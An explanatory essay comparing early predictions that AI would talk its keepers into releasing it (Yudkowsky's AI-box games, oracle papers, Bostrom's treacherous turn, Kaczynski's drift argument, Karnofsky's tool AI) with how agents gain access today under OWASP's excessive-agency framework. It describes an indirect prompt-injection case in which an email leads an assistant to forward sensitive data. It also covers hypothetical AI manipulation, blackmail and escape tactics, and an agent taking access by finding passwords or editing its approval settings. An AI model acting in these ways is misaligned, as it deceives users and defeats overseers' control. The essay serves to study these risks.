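# Early predictions that AI would manipulate people into giving it power, compared with how AI agents get access today

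## What is excessive agency, and by what routes can an AI system come to have it?

Excessive agency is a computer-security term for an AI system's power to do more than its task requires. For example, an assistant that summarizes a person's incoming email only needs to read messages. If the developer connects it to the mailbox through a component that can also send and delete messages, the assistant can do those things too.

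The extra power matters when something goes wrong. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives an example in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the AI. When the assistant reads the email to summarize it, it follows the instructions, searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards what it finds to the attacker. It could not forward anything without the power to send email. Security specialists call this kind of attack an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's commands reach the AI inside material that it processes for somebody else.

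From about 2002, writers on AI risk predicted that AI systems would gain power by manipulating people. They argued that a confined AI could use deception, pressure or great persuasive skill to get its human keepers to give it more freedom. AI systems now have wide access to files, accounts and code. Comparing this with the prediction requires knowing whether the systems manipulated someone into giving them access, people gave it for their own reasons, or the systems took it by technical means.

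### Agents, permissions and least privilege

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text and cannot open a mailbox by itself, so developers give it tools. The model writes a request in a set format, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a definition of agents as "models using tools in a loop" from a workshop at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic noted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that the field has no agreed definition. For its own research, the company counted as an agent any AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. By that definition, the email assistant is an agent even if it can only fetch messages, while a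 chatbot without tools is not.

What an agent can do with its tools depends on its permissions. A permission is a technical or explicit authorization to use a resource or take a kind of action. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper that is still a standard reference in the field, illustrated the idea by contrasting permission to read with permission to write. Gmail draws finer lines. An app that wants to reach a Gmail account must declare one or more "scopes", which are named levels of access, and the user sees them and agrees to them when installing the app. Google offers developers these among others:

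| Gmail scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Metadata | View labels and headers, but not the body of a message |
| Read-only | View messages and settings |
| Send | Send email on the user's behalf |
| Modify | Read, compose and send email, but not delete it permanently at once |
| Full access | Read, compose, send and permanently delete all email |

An assistant that works through the whole inbox needs the read-only scope, because the metadata scope would not let it see what the messages contain. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that will do, and says users are more likely to grant limited, clearly described access. Even the read-only scope is in Google's "restricted" category, which gets the strictest review, because it gives access to the whole mailbox.

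An assistant's technical permissions can differ from what its user has explicitly authorized. For example, a user may tell the assistant never to send email but give it a login that allows sending. The only safeguard is then the model's compliance with the instruction. OWASP advises developers not to rely on this. It recommends that the receiving system, here the mail server, check every request against the rules instead of leaving the decision to the model.

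Such advice applies the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should get only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder gave two main reasons for it. A program with few privileges can do little damage through an accident or error, and investigators have fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. The principle was meant for ordinary software and its users, but it fits AI agents with little adjustment. One definition in *least privilege*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers "processes acting on behalf of users".

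Least privilege is defined relative to a task, so excessive agency is too. Permission to send email is excessive for an assistant that only summarizes it but necessary for one that answers it. Wide access is therefore not excessive in itself, and counting the agents that can send email would not show how many have excessive agency. Excess is easiest to judge when the task is narrow. If someone installs an agent to "help with my work," the task is too vague to measure the agent's access against, and two careful people could disagree about how much is too much.

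### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP formally defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that makes damaging actions possible when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The definition applies whether the model invented something or an attacker planted instructions. It therefore does not require the AI to intend anything, and an agent can have excessive agency for years without doing any harm. Google takes a similar view in its guidance for Android app developers. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* attributes the problem mainly to a range of actions that is "too broad and poorly controlled", rather than to the model's ability to act.

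OWASP traces excessive agency to three root causes that often occur together: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The 2026 edition of its list keeps all three and ranks excessive agency third among the risks of LLM applications, according to the security-testing firm Citadelo in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

An agent has excessive functionality when it has tools, or functions within a tool, that its job does not require. In the email case, the developer chose a component for reading mail, but it can also send mail. Excessive functionality can arise through neglect, as when a developer tries out a tool, replaces it with a better one and leaves the old one connected. Open-ended tools are a more serious source. A developer may add a tool that runs any command on the computer just to save summaries to a file, but the agent could also use it to send mail,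 even if the mailbox's own send function were removed. OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files.

Excessive permissions come from the login an agent uses rather than from its tools. The login lets the agent do more in other systems than its task requires. If the assistant connects to Gmail with the full-access scope, the mail server will accept commands to send or delete mail. With the read-only scope, the server will refuse them, even if the tool contains a send function. The login may also give access to too many people's data. OWASP gives the example of a tool that should read one user's documents but connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's. An email assistant built this way could read the whole company's mail.

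Excessive autonomy means that an agent takes consequential actions without anyone checking them first. The assistant in the email case both writes the forwarding message and sends it. OWASP's remedy is to have the user review every draft and press "send". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent operates without changing its capabilities or environment. For example, the same model with the same mailbox tools can wait for the user's approval before sending each message, or send them all without approval.

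Approval prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse one action, are the usual way to limit autonomy. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for this type of rule, which someone must follow before getting access so that a person has a chance to judge whether the access is needed. Under the default settings that Anthropic described in February 2026, its programming agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of each action. Users can instead choose auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking about each action. People who answer many prompts may also start to pay less attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. If that happens, the agent's autonomy grows in practice even though its settings stay the same.

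Any of the three remedies could have stopped the attack on the mailbox. Leaving out the send function or using a read-only login works even when the user isn't paying attention, but reviewing each draft works only if the user reads it and notices that something is wrong.

### How an agent's access can widen

The root causes describe what the excess agency consists of, but not how the agent got it. OWASP, writing for developers, assumes that a developer granted it. Early writers on AI risk instead imagined a boxed AI, one that can affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as text that one person reads. That person, the gatekeeper, has the authority to release the AI or widen its access, so the AI's obvious way out is to get the gatekeeper to do so.

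**Manipulation.** An AI manipulates someone when it influences them by deception, pressure or the exploitation of a weakness. Suppose the email assistant has read-only access and falsely tells its user that a hacker is about to take over the account, and that it can stop the attack only if it has full access. The user is alarmed and agrees. This is social engineering, which means getting access by influencing a person who can grant it rather than by breaking a technical barrier. Human fraudsters regularly do this by phoning employees and pretending to be from the IT department.

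People sometimes give an AI system excessive access for their own reasons, with the AI playing no part in the decision. A developer may pick the component with the most functions to save time, or a user may switch on auto-approval to get a job finished. Sometimes the software makes broad access easier to grant than narrow access. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a thread on the user forum of the automation tool n8n, one user had set up a Google project with read-only access to Gmail and found that signing in "only works if I grant full permission". Another user explained that n8n's built-in Gmail login automatically adds the scopes for modifying and composing mail, and that Google returns an error if the user declines them. The workaround was to set up a custom login by hand. A single thread cannot show how common this is, but it shows how someone who wants to follow least privilege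 can come under pressure to abandon it without any persuasion from an AI.

The pressure in that example came from a product's design. A company may go further and mislead its customers about how much access its agent needs. In that case, the company would be manipulating people. This would not confirm the prediction that an AI would manipulate people into giving it power, unless the AI had helped mislead the customers.

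**Taking access by technical means.** An agent can also gain access without approval from anyone authorized to grant it. A read-only assistant might find an administrator's password in an old email and log in with it. It might also exploit a flaw in the mail software, or edit the file that determines when it has to ask for approval.

Excessive agency is hard to rule out when some permissions affect others. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a user, O'Hara, could get access to a certain file. To answer that, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the record of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who is allowed to change that record, and so on. Similarly, if an AI agent can rewrite its own settings, the list of its current permissions understates what it can reach.

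In a prompt injection, such as the attack on the mailbox, an outsider deceives an AI into misusing access it already has. This is easy to confuse with manipulation by an AI, in which the AI deceives people. The attack may leave the AI's permissions unchanged.

A single agent can also get its access by more than one route. A user who freely gives an agent a tool for running any command may not realize that the agent can use it to search the computer for passwords. If the agent then finds a password and uses it, it gains access that the user did not grant. Broad access alone doesn't show how the agent got it, so an investigator would need the messages the agent sent before each grant, the record of who changed which setting, and a log of the logins the agent used.

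### Why an open, truthful request is not manipulation

Agents often ask for access. Anthropic lists requests for missing credentials, tokens or access among the common reasons Claude Code stops mid-task. Any comparison with the early prediction depends heavily on whether such requests count as manipulation.

Suppose the user asks the read-only email assistant to accept an invitation. The assistant replies that it cannot send mail with its present access, and that the user can either grant it permission to send or answer the invitation personally. This request influences the user, who might never have thought of widening the assistant's access otherwise. But everything in it is true, the stated reason is the real one, and a user who refuses loses only the convenience. The request leaves the user better able to decide, whereas a lie about a hacker gets a "yes" that the user would probably have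 withheld on learning the facts. An agent can also argue for wider access without manipulating its user, provided that it gives sound reasons and includes the reasons against.

The early writers worried about an AI that gets around human judgment, and a request that leaves the decision to the user is a poor example of that. If every request counted as manipulation, the prediction would be trivially correct, because a mapping app that asks to use a phone's location would already confirm it.

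A polite request can still be manipulative, and some requests are hard to classify. The assistant might ask for full access to the mailbox when it only needs permission to send. If it leaves out the narrower option to get the broader one, it deceives by omission, but if its developer wrote the request that way out of habit, the permissions are excessive without any manipulation. An agent that repeats a request after each refusal until the user gives in is applying pressure, even if everything it says is true. Approval fatigue can also lead a user to approve a truthful request without reading it. The user has then been careless, but the agent has not manipulated anyone merely by asking. It would be manipulating the user if it sent many requests, or held back an important one until late in the day, because a tired user is more likely to agree. The requests could be worded identically in both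 cases, so an observer would need evidence of why the agent sent them when it did.

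## How was an AI supposed to talk people into giving it more power?

The prediction began as a reply to a safety proposal. In the early 2000s, people who discussed advanced AI online often suggested that its builders keep it in a sealed computer and exchange only text with it until they were sure it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to the SL4 mailing list, presents the dispute as a conversation. One speaker makes the proposal, and the other answers that it might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one well above human intelligence, would simply convince its keepers to let it out. The second speaker argues that "Humans are not secure," so better locks would not help.

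Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, treated the gatekeeper as the weakest part of the security system. Over the next fifteen years, other writers, several of them at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the idea but kept its basic structure.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

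1. The AI is in a box, so it can affect the world only through a narrow channel.
2. Wider access would help the AI achieve its goals.
3. Through the channel, the AI can communicate with someone who is able to widen its access.
4. The AI's skill at influencing that person exceeds the person's ability to resist.
5. Therefore, the person will release the AI or widen its access.

Yudkowsky did not have to defend the assumption of a box, because his opponents had proposed it. The assumption could still be false, since builders might connect their AI to the outside world from the start, or the box might have a technical flaw. In either case the AI would not need to persuade anyone, so the danger could be real even if the prediction about persuasion was wrong.

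The claim that wider access would serve the AI's goals is based on the general point that most goals are easier to achieve with more information, money and freedom to act. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply this to "oracles", AIs that can only answer questions. They argue that most oracles will have a motive to gain control by manipulating the people who read their answers. For example, an oracle rewarded for accurately forecasting a share price would get more reward if it could trade the shares and make its forecasts come true. The motive disappears if nothing people do with an answer can affect the oracle's reward, and Armstrong and O'Rourke designed an oracle along those lines.

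A motive to escape would also make good behavior in the box hard to interpret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI with harmful goals has a reason to act friendly while it is weak, because its keepers are more likely to release a friendly AI. The keepers would therefore learn little from months of helpful answers, since they could expect the same answers from a safe AI and a dangerous one waiting to be released.

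The AI must also be able to reach someone who can help it. It will normally have a reader, because there would be little point in building an AI whose output nobody read. If the reader doesn't have the key, the AI could persuade them to persuade the person who does. It could also find someone with no authority at all. Yudkowsky noted that if security were lax enough, a real AI might escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone".

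The philosopher David Chalmers looked for a way to let people watch an AI without giving it anyone to persuade. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of a talk by Chalmers, says that builders would create the AI inside a simulated world, give it no outside information and no hint that its world was simulated, and proceed slowly. They could observe the simulation, but the AI could not detect their reactions. That would make persuasion much harder, because the AI could not adjust its message to how people responded. In *The Singularity*, the 2010 paper based on the talk, Chalmers was pessimistic about how long this could last. He thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape from a virtual world almost certainly would.

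Such isolation is even harder with an oracle, because people have to ask it questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, warns that a superintelligent oracle could infer a great deal from any question. The people asking would have no way to calculate how much they had revealed.

Most of the disagreement concerns the AI's skill at influencing people. Yudkowsky expected great skill because a transhuman AI would think both faster and better than a human. In the oracle paper's account, an AI running a thousand times faster than a person could research and weigh every reply without a noticeable pause. Its builders could train it in a skill once and copy the result, or save it when it was performing especially well and reload that version whenever its performance dropped. The paper compares the oracle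 to a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who cooperate perfectly at high speed, and concludes that social engineering would be its fastest way to gain power. Bostrom's book likewise lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have, which it could use, for example, to persuade its gatekeepers to let it out.

These are reasons to expect an AI to be persuasive, but they don't measure how persuasive it would be. Extra thinking time helps only if some message would work on the person in question, and nobody knew whether such a message existed for every gatekeeper. Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote that it was unclear how easily an AI could manipulate people through its answers, or what precautions people would take. They therefore assumed the worst, that at least one of the answers available to the oracle would lead to its release. This assumption is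 sensible when designing a safeguard, since a design that survives the worst case will survive easier ones, but it isn't evidence that an AI would be that persuasive.

The premise that the AI is skilled at persuasion is also hard to reconcile with the premise that it is confined to a box. Colin Hales (2002) objected on the mailing list that an AI could learn to understand people well enough to argue with its jailer only by living in their world, which would mean it had never been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but replied that people would then propose a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or would train the AI in the outside world and confine it afterward. An AI confined after such training would already know a lot about people.

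### The levers that the early writers named

Early writers said more about the kinds of influence an AI might use than about the words it would say. The wiki page *AI Boxing* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, adds a few speculative ideas to those in the research papers.

| Lever | How it would work | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Promised benefits | The AI offers an end to poverty, disease or war, or whatever the gatekeeper personally wants | *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* |
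| Moral appeal | It argues that giving it power or freedom is the right thing to do | *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* |
| Rivalry | It exploits competition between people and weaknesses in their institutions | *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* |
| Feigned benevolence | It behaves well so that people will trust it | Armstrong and O'Rourke |
| Bribery and blackmail | It pays the gatekeeper, or threatens to do harm | Armstrong and O'Rourke |
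| Threats against copies | It threatens to simulate the gatekeeper millions of times and torture the copies | LessWrong |
| Harmful gifts | It supplies a useful technology with a hidden flaw | *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* |

The threat against copies depends on the gatekeeper's uncertainty. If the AI creates millions of conscious copies of the gatekeeper and puts them all in the same situation, a gatekeeper who is about to refuse cannot rule out being one of them.

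Some of these methods would not always be manipulation. An AI that had a real cure for cancer and openly asked for internet access in return would be bargaining. The oracle paper points out that altruism offers no protection against such an offer, since the people most moved by others' suffering would have the most reason to accept. But an AI with no cure could send the gatekeeper the same message. With a harmful gift, the gatekeeper never decides to widen the AI's access, but accepts a blueprint or a medicine with a hidden flaw that serves the AI's aims.

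### The AI-box experiment

The skeptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue replied that no message could work on someone determined to say no. Yudkowsky offered to test this in a private text chat, with himself playing the AI and the skeptic playing the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum.

The first game took place in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, for $10, and the second in July against David McFadzean, for $20. Both gatekeepers released the AI. The players had agreed beforehand only to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky wrote in a follow-up message that the second game lasted about four hours. He explained that the gatekeeper had to listen for only two hours, but the AI player could continue for as long as the gatekeeper was willing to stay.

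Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set of rules, and reported that he had voluntarily followed the restrictions on the AI player in both games. The AI player may lie and use any argument within the story, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up, but can resist with logic or illogic, refuse flatly, or drop out of character. The AI player decides what happens when the gatekeeper tests the AI. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can answer "here's a cure", and both must treat it as real, but the gatekeeper can still refuse to release the AI. The gatekeeper has the final say in any dispute about the rules.

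The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to another question does not count. Nor does it count if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine, or gives the AI an "input-only" internet connection that can send any web request. Yudkowsky thought a real AI could obviously use either of the last two to get loose, but he excluded them because the dispute was about whether an AI could change a person's mind. An AI player can therefore gain a great deal of power and still lose. In one later game, the player obtained the records of 500 hospitals, live video from people's phones and permission to release medical nanobots into the atmosphere, but lost because the gatekeeper never agreed to release the AI.

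After the first two games, people began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release the AI. His essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games at these stakes. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he didn't like "the person I turned into when I started to lose". The AI was therefore released in three of the five games, a result the oracle paper later cited as evidence that even a human can talk their way out of the box.

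Yudkowsky has never published the conversations. In July 2002, Yudkowsky explained on the mailing list that people would read a transcript and decide that the argument would not have worked on them. They would find it harder to believe they were immune if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper. The essay reveals only that Yudkowsky used no clever trick or bribe and "just did it the hard way".

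### Games by other players

Justin Corwin ran 26 games and, according to LessWrong, won many but not all. He set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had volunteered.

The most detailed accounts from a repeat player come from a LessWrong user called Tuxedage, who lost a first game as the AI in January 2013 and beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic later that year. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes the stricter rules Tuxedage set for that game. Gatekeepers could no longer browse other websites while playing or type "k" after every message without thinking about it, both of which Yudkowsky's version allowed. In the post, Tuxedage advises AI players to prepare a script, keep the gatekeeper too busy to think, and rely on "emotional trickery", but also says that the gatekeeper should win by default and that exceptions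 are statistical anomalies.

In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage describes accepting two more challenges, for a fee of $300 a game that would rise to $750 for a win, and losing both. One opponent, Alexei, had insisted that the gatekeeper decide the facts of the imaginary world. If the AI argued that 150,000 people would die for each day of delay, Alexei could answer that nobody dies in this world. The other opponent, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours. Tuxedage had expected to win with 90% and 85% probability, while the gatekeepers had put Tuxedage's chances at 2% and below 1%. Both gatekeepers said afterward that they had nearly given in and now thought Tuxedage would beat an average person most of the time.

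*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes one win for the AI side that has a public log. Pinkgothic played the AI against a regular online role-playing partner who had put the AI's chance of winning at zero. A moral argument, built up in steps, seems to have worked. The AI said that confinement was cruel and was wearing down its mind, so it might soon become useless. It then realized that its keepers could deal with this by restoring it from a backup, and that they might already have done so, perhaps many times, so that it was reliving the same imprisonment without remembering. It begged the gatekeeper to say that this was the first time. The gatekeeper asked a few more questions and let it out.

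A colleague from the LessWrong community, who reviewed the game as a neutral third party, accepted the win but was concerned that the gatekeeper may have been more trusting because the players had agreed that competent people had built the AI. The gatekeeper also forgot to check the clock and released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes, though the players had agreed that the AI would lose at two and a half hours.

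In a more recent game, a gatekeeper called Datawitch released a housemate called Ra, who was playing the AI, after about four hours. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to anyone but a superintelligence. Datawitch reports in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* that they played for no money because $20 would have meant nothing to a well-paid software engineer. Several readers were unconvinced and offered to play as the gatekeeper, two of them staking at least $10,000 against $1,000. New players in the AI role have also continued to lose, as in the game described from the loser's side in *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*.

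### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky rightly called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three releases in the five original games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the games had been a random sample, which they were not. The first two gatekeepers had taken a public position that the game then tested, the later ones were curious enough to risk thousands of dollars, and most of the other players belonged to a small community that already took the danger seriously. The overall success rate is also unknown, because nobody keeps a complete record. One of Datawitch's readers, who had won as a gatekeeper, suggested that people seldom report games in which the AI predictably fails.

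Another reader pointed out that, because the transcripts are unpublished, an outsider cannot tell whether the gatekeeper was really persuaded or just agreed to announce a release, perhaps because a win for the AI would make people take AI risk more seriously. The rules forbid real-world inducements, but only the two players can know whether they followed them. There is no evidence that any players cheated, and outsiders who read some of Tuxedage's logs confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Still, secrecy prevents anyone from studying which arguments worked and whether they would have worked on someone guarding a real AI.

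The gatekeepers' motives are uncertain too. Hal Finney (2002), a member of the mailing list, was impressed by the first results but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been, and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that other people question each gatekeeper in public before the game to show how firm their commitment was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to the page of rules. Tuxedage similarly wondered whether gatekeepers who had paid $300 to play gave praise to justify the expense to themselves.

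The game may overstate or understate the danger. Every gatekeeper knows that typing the words will release nothing, which makes it easier to give in. But the AI player is only human and has a few hours, while a real gatekeeper might face a far more capable AI every working day. Datawitch thought that wins under such handicaps were at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could talk its way out. One reader suggested prisons as a better comparison, since prisoners have a strong motive to talk their guards into releasing them and hardly ever succeed. The stakes there are real for both sides, but prisoners, like the human players, are no more intelligent than the people guarding them.

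Yudkowsky said the point of the games was to show that people were wrong to rely on the claim "I can't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say" that would work. He didn't need to measure a success rate for this, because a single honest release by someone who had been sure of refusing is enough to show that such confidence is unreliable. Alexei drew the same lesson despite winning, and called the failure to think of a persuasive argument "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded". But the games give no way to estimate how often a real AI would succeed against a real gatekeeper, and they cannot show that it would succeed against everyone.

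### Objections and the replies to them

The most common objection was that the gatekeeper can just say no. Forum users who heard about the first two games boasted that they could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky answers that the AI "would make you want to let it out", so a resolution made beforehand would not last. This answer restates the premise that the AI is skilled at persuasion, so someone who doubts that premise has no reason to accept it.

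According to Yudkowsky, supporters of the box planned to keep the AI confined "until it convinces us that it's Friendly". A gatekeeper who follows that plan has to listen to the AI's case and be willing to act on it, which gives the AI a chance to persuade them. Always refusing would defeat the AI, but it would also mean never releasing a safe one. A gatekeeper could avoid this problem by relying on evidence that the AI does not control, such as an outside team's inspection of its code. The game leaves out this option because the AI player decides what every inspection finds.

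In a commentary carried by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci responded to Chalmers's ideas by asking why people could not simply unplug the machines. They could, if they recognized the danger in time and still wanted to. But an AI that can persuade people to release it can presumably also persuade them to leave it running, and the oracle paper adds that they might come to depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Unplugging is therefore most useful when a fixed warning sign triggers it automatically, so that nobody has to be persuaded first.

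The standard game has one gatekeeper, who may not consult friends or make the AI address a committee. Adding gatekeepers seems an obvious improvement, since the AI would have to persuade several people and any of them could raise the alarm. Yudkowsky listed committees among possible future variants. In one, the AI can speak privately to each member, and any member is physically able to release it but has no right to do so alone. The oracle paper argues that an AI could exploit rivalries within a group. That is plausible if the members compete, but less so if they report every private conversation to each other. After winning, pinkgothic remarked that the losing gatekeeper would do well in real life, with time to step away and consult other people. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about organizations that require several independent approvals.

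Other proposals restricted the AI's answers. The oracle paper considers an AI that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and concludes that social engineering would take it considerably longer. It would still be possible, since a long series of answers could carry a hidden message or steer people's decisions. The paper also suggests resetting the AI after each run, which would disrupt long-term plans, and putting the same question to several AIs that cannot communicate, so that a lie would succeed only if they all told the same one.

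Armstrong and O'Rourke turned the idea of short answers into what they call a low-bandwidth oracle. Its operators write a list of answers they consider safe, and the oracle can only choose from the list. Its reward must depend on one answer at a time, or it might spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking replies. The same problem can arise with two oracles. Suppose the operators believe any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. If they ask two oracles for 5 bits each, the two halves may form a dangerous message even if each is harmless alone. The operators can avoid this only if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle.

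Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows long answers but removes the motive to manipulate. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, which they call erasures, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer for accuracy. On all other occasions the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before people read what it wrote. Its reward is

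R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity that the oracle has to predict, o is its answer, and S is a score that is highest, on average, when o equals the expected value of F. One such score is −(F − o)². An answer that talks its readers into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because the oracle is rewarded only when it has no readers. Its best strategy is to predict what F would be if nobody saw the prediction.

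To illustrate how this design loses accuracy, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. In their example, a company whose forecast was published earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if its published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts but not when they were public, because it had learned to predict profits in a world without them. The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment does not test the design's protection against manipulation. That protection also depends on a scoring system that the AI cannot tamper with, and on operators who continue to use the design even when a less restricted AI would be more useful to them.

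## Who expected people to hand over access without being manipulated?

An AI stays boxed only as long as its operators want it to, and a less restricted AI would usually be more useful to them. Some writers thought this was enough to give machines power without any deception. They expected people to hand over decisions and access for convenience, come to depend on the results, and feel pressure to keep up with competitors who had done the same. This prediction was in print before Yudkowsky played the first AI-box game in 2002.

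### Drifting into dependence

The best-known early statement of the idea that people would hand over access without being manipulated is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an article for the magazine *Wired*. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but "saw some merit in the reasoning" and felt compelled to confront it.

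The passage supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people. Kaczynski expected readers to object that humanity would never be foolish enough to hand such machines all the power. He answered that people would let machines make more of their decisions as society grew more complex and machines more intelligent, because the machines' decisions would bring better results. People would not voluntarily hand over power, and the machines would not seize it. Eventually the decisions that kept the system running would be too complex for any human to make, and people would be so dependent on the machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

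Kaczynski also considered the possibility that humans would keep control. He thought a tiny elite would then control the large systems, and everyone else would be at its mercy because nobody would need their work.

The drift argument does not require machines to want anything or to be good at persuasion, so it avoids the most disputed premise of the argument about boxed AI. At each step people simply choose the better option, without ever deciding on the overall result. Kaczynski could therefore deny that people would voluntarily hand over power while describing a long series of voluntary decisions.

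It is less clear why people would never stop partway. A hospital that relied on software to plan treatment could still pay doctors to practice without it. The passage rules this out mainly by assuming that machines are better at everything, which would make the extra doctors look like a waste of money. The passage is also about decisions rather than permissions. A government that always followed a machine's advice would give it enormous power, even if the machine could only display text.

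An oracle could also gain power this way. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy or society "that we dare not turn it off", whatever it did. It would have gained that power while still in its box, without its gatekeeper ever agreeing to widen its access.

Joy found a different mechanism, competition, in a book by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

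### The argument that a sealed AI is useless

According to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, skeptics of AI risk used to say that nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom, and that its builders would surely let it affect the world only through well-trained, suspicious gatekeepers. Yudkowsky and Soares opposed this view and are recalling it about fifteen years later, but their account fits the proposals for a sealed computer that Yudkowsky was answering in 2002.

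Yudkowsky and Soares say they replied that it is easy to make an AI safe by isolating it. Builders could bury its computers under a dozen meters of concrete and never go near them. But the AI would then be useless, because it can help cure a disease or invent something only if somebody acts on what it produces. Suppose it may talk only to one person, Alice, who builds the technology it describes without fully understanding it. The AI can then affect the world through Alice. It may not have manipulated her at all, because following its instructions was the purpose of the project.

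The argument shows that isolating an AI has a drawback, but not that every AI that is not fully isolated is equally dangerous. A sales forecast that an employee can compare with last year's figures gives an AI far less influence than a login to the company's bank account, and the forecast is still useful. How much access people would give an AI depends on what they want from it and what they fear.

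Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, observed that plans to confine an AI assume its builders want to confine it. One cautious group's success may do little good if another group builds an AI and deliberately sets it free. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists economic benefit or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, and ethical or philosophical reasons among the motives for releasing an AI. The creators might even put the AI in charge of a major corporation.

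### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought an AI could be very useful without acting at all. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticized Yudkowsky's organization for neglecting this possibility. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

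Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. A tool then explains the calculation to a person in a form they can understand, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build a program that only does the calculation and explains it.

Karnofsky's tool differs from the boxed AI that earlier writers imagined, which had goals of its own and was held captive by people. The tool has no goals and therefore no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky expected a highly intelligent tool to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent. He also thought it should be the default picture of advanced AI, since practically all existing software could run as a tool.

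People had already told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. He replied that, according to conventional wisdom, it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world until one is very sure that it will be helpful. In his view, a programmer who did so would be ignoring that wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and he proposed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He explained what should happen if there is a race, but gave little reason to think there won't be one.

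Karnofsky also allowed for a careful kind of handover. A tool might need to collect more data, and people could give it more autonomy to do so by skipping particular steps of human review once it was clear that they worked as intended. In the comments, a system administrator described routinely doing something similar. The administrator would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The aim was to free up time for other work, not to compete for power. Learning to do this without causing damage had taken long experience and many errors, and there were still surprises.

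*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reposted the argument for separate discussion, drew similar replies. One reader pointed to self-driving cars, autopilots and high-frequency trading, and predicted, "Tools won't remain mere tools for long."

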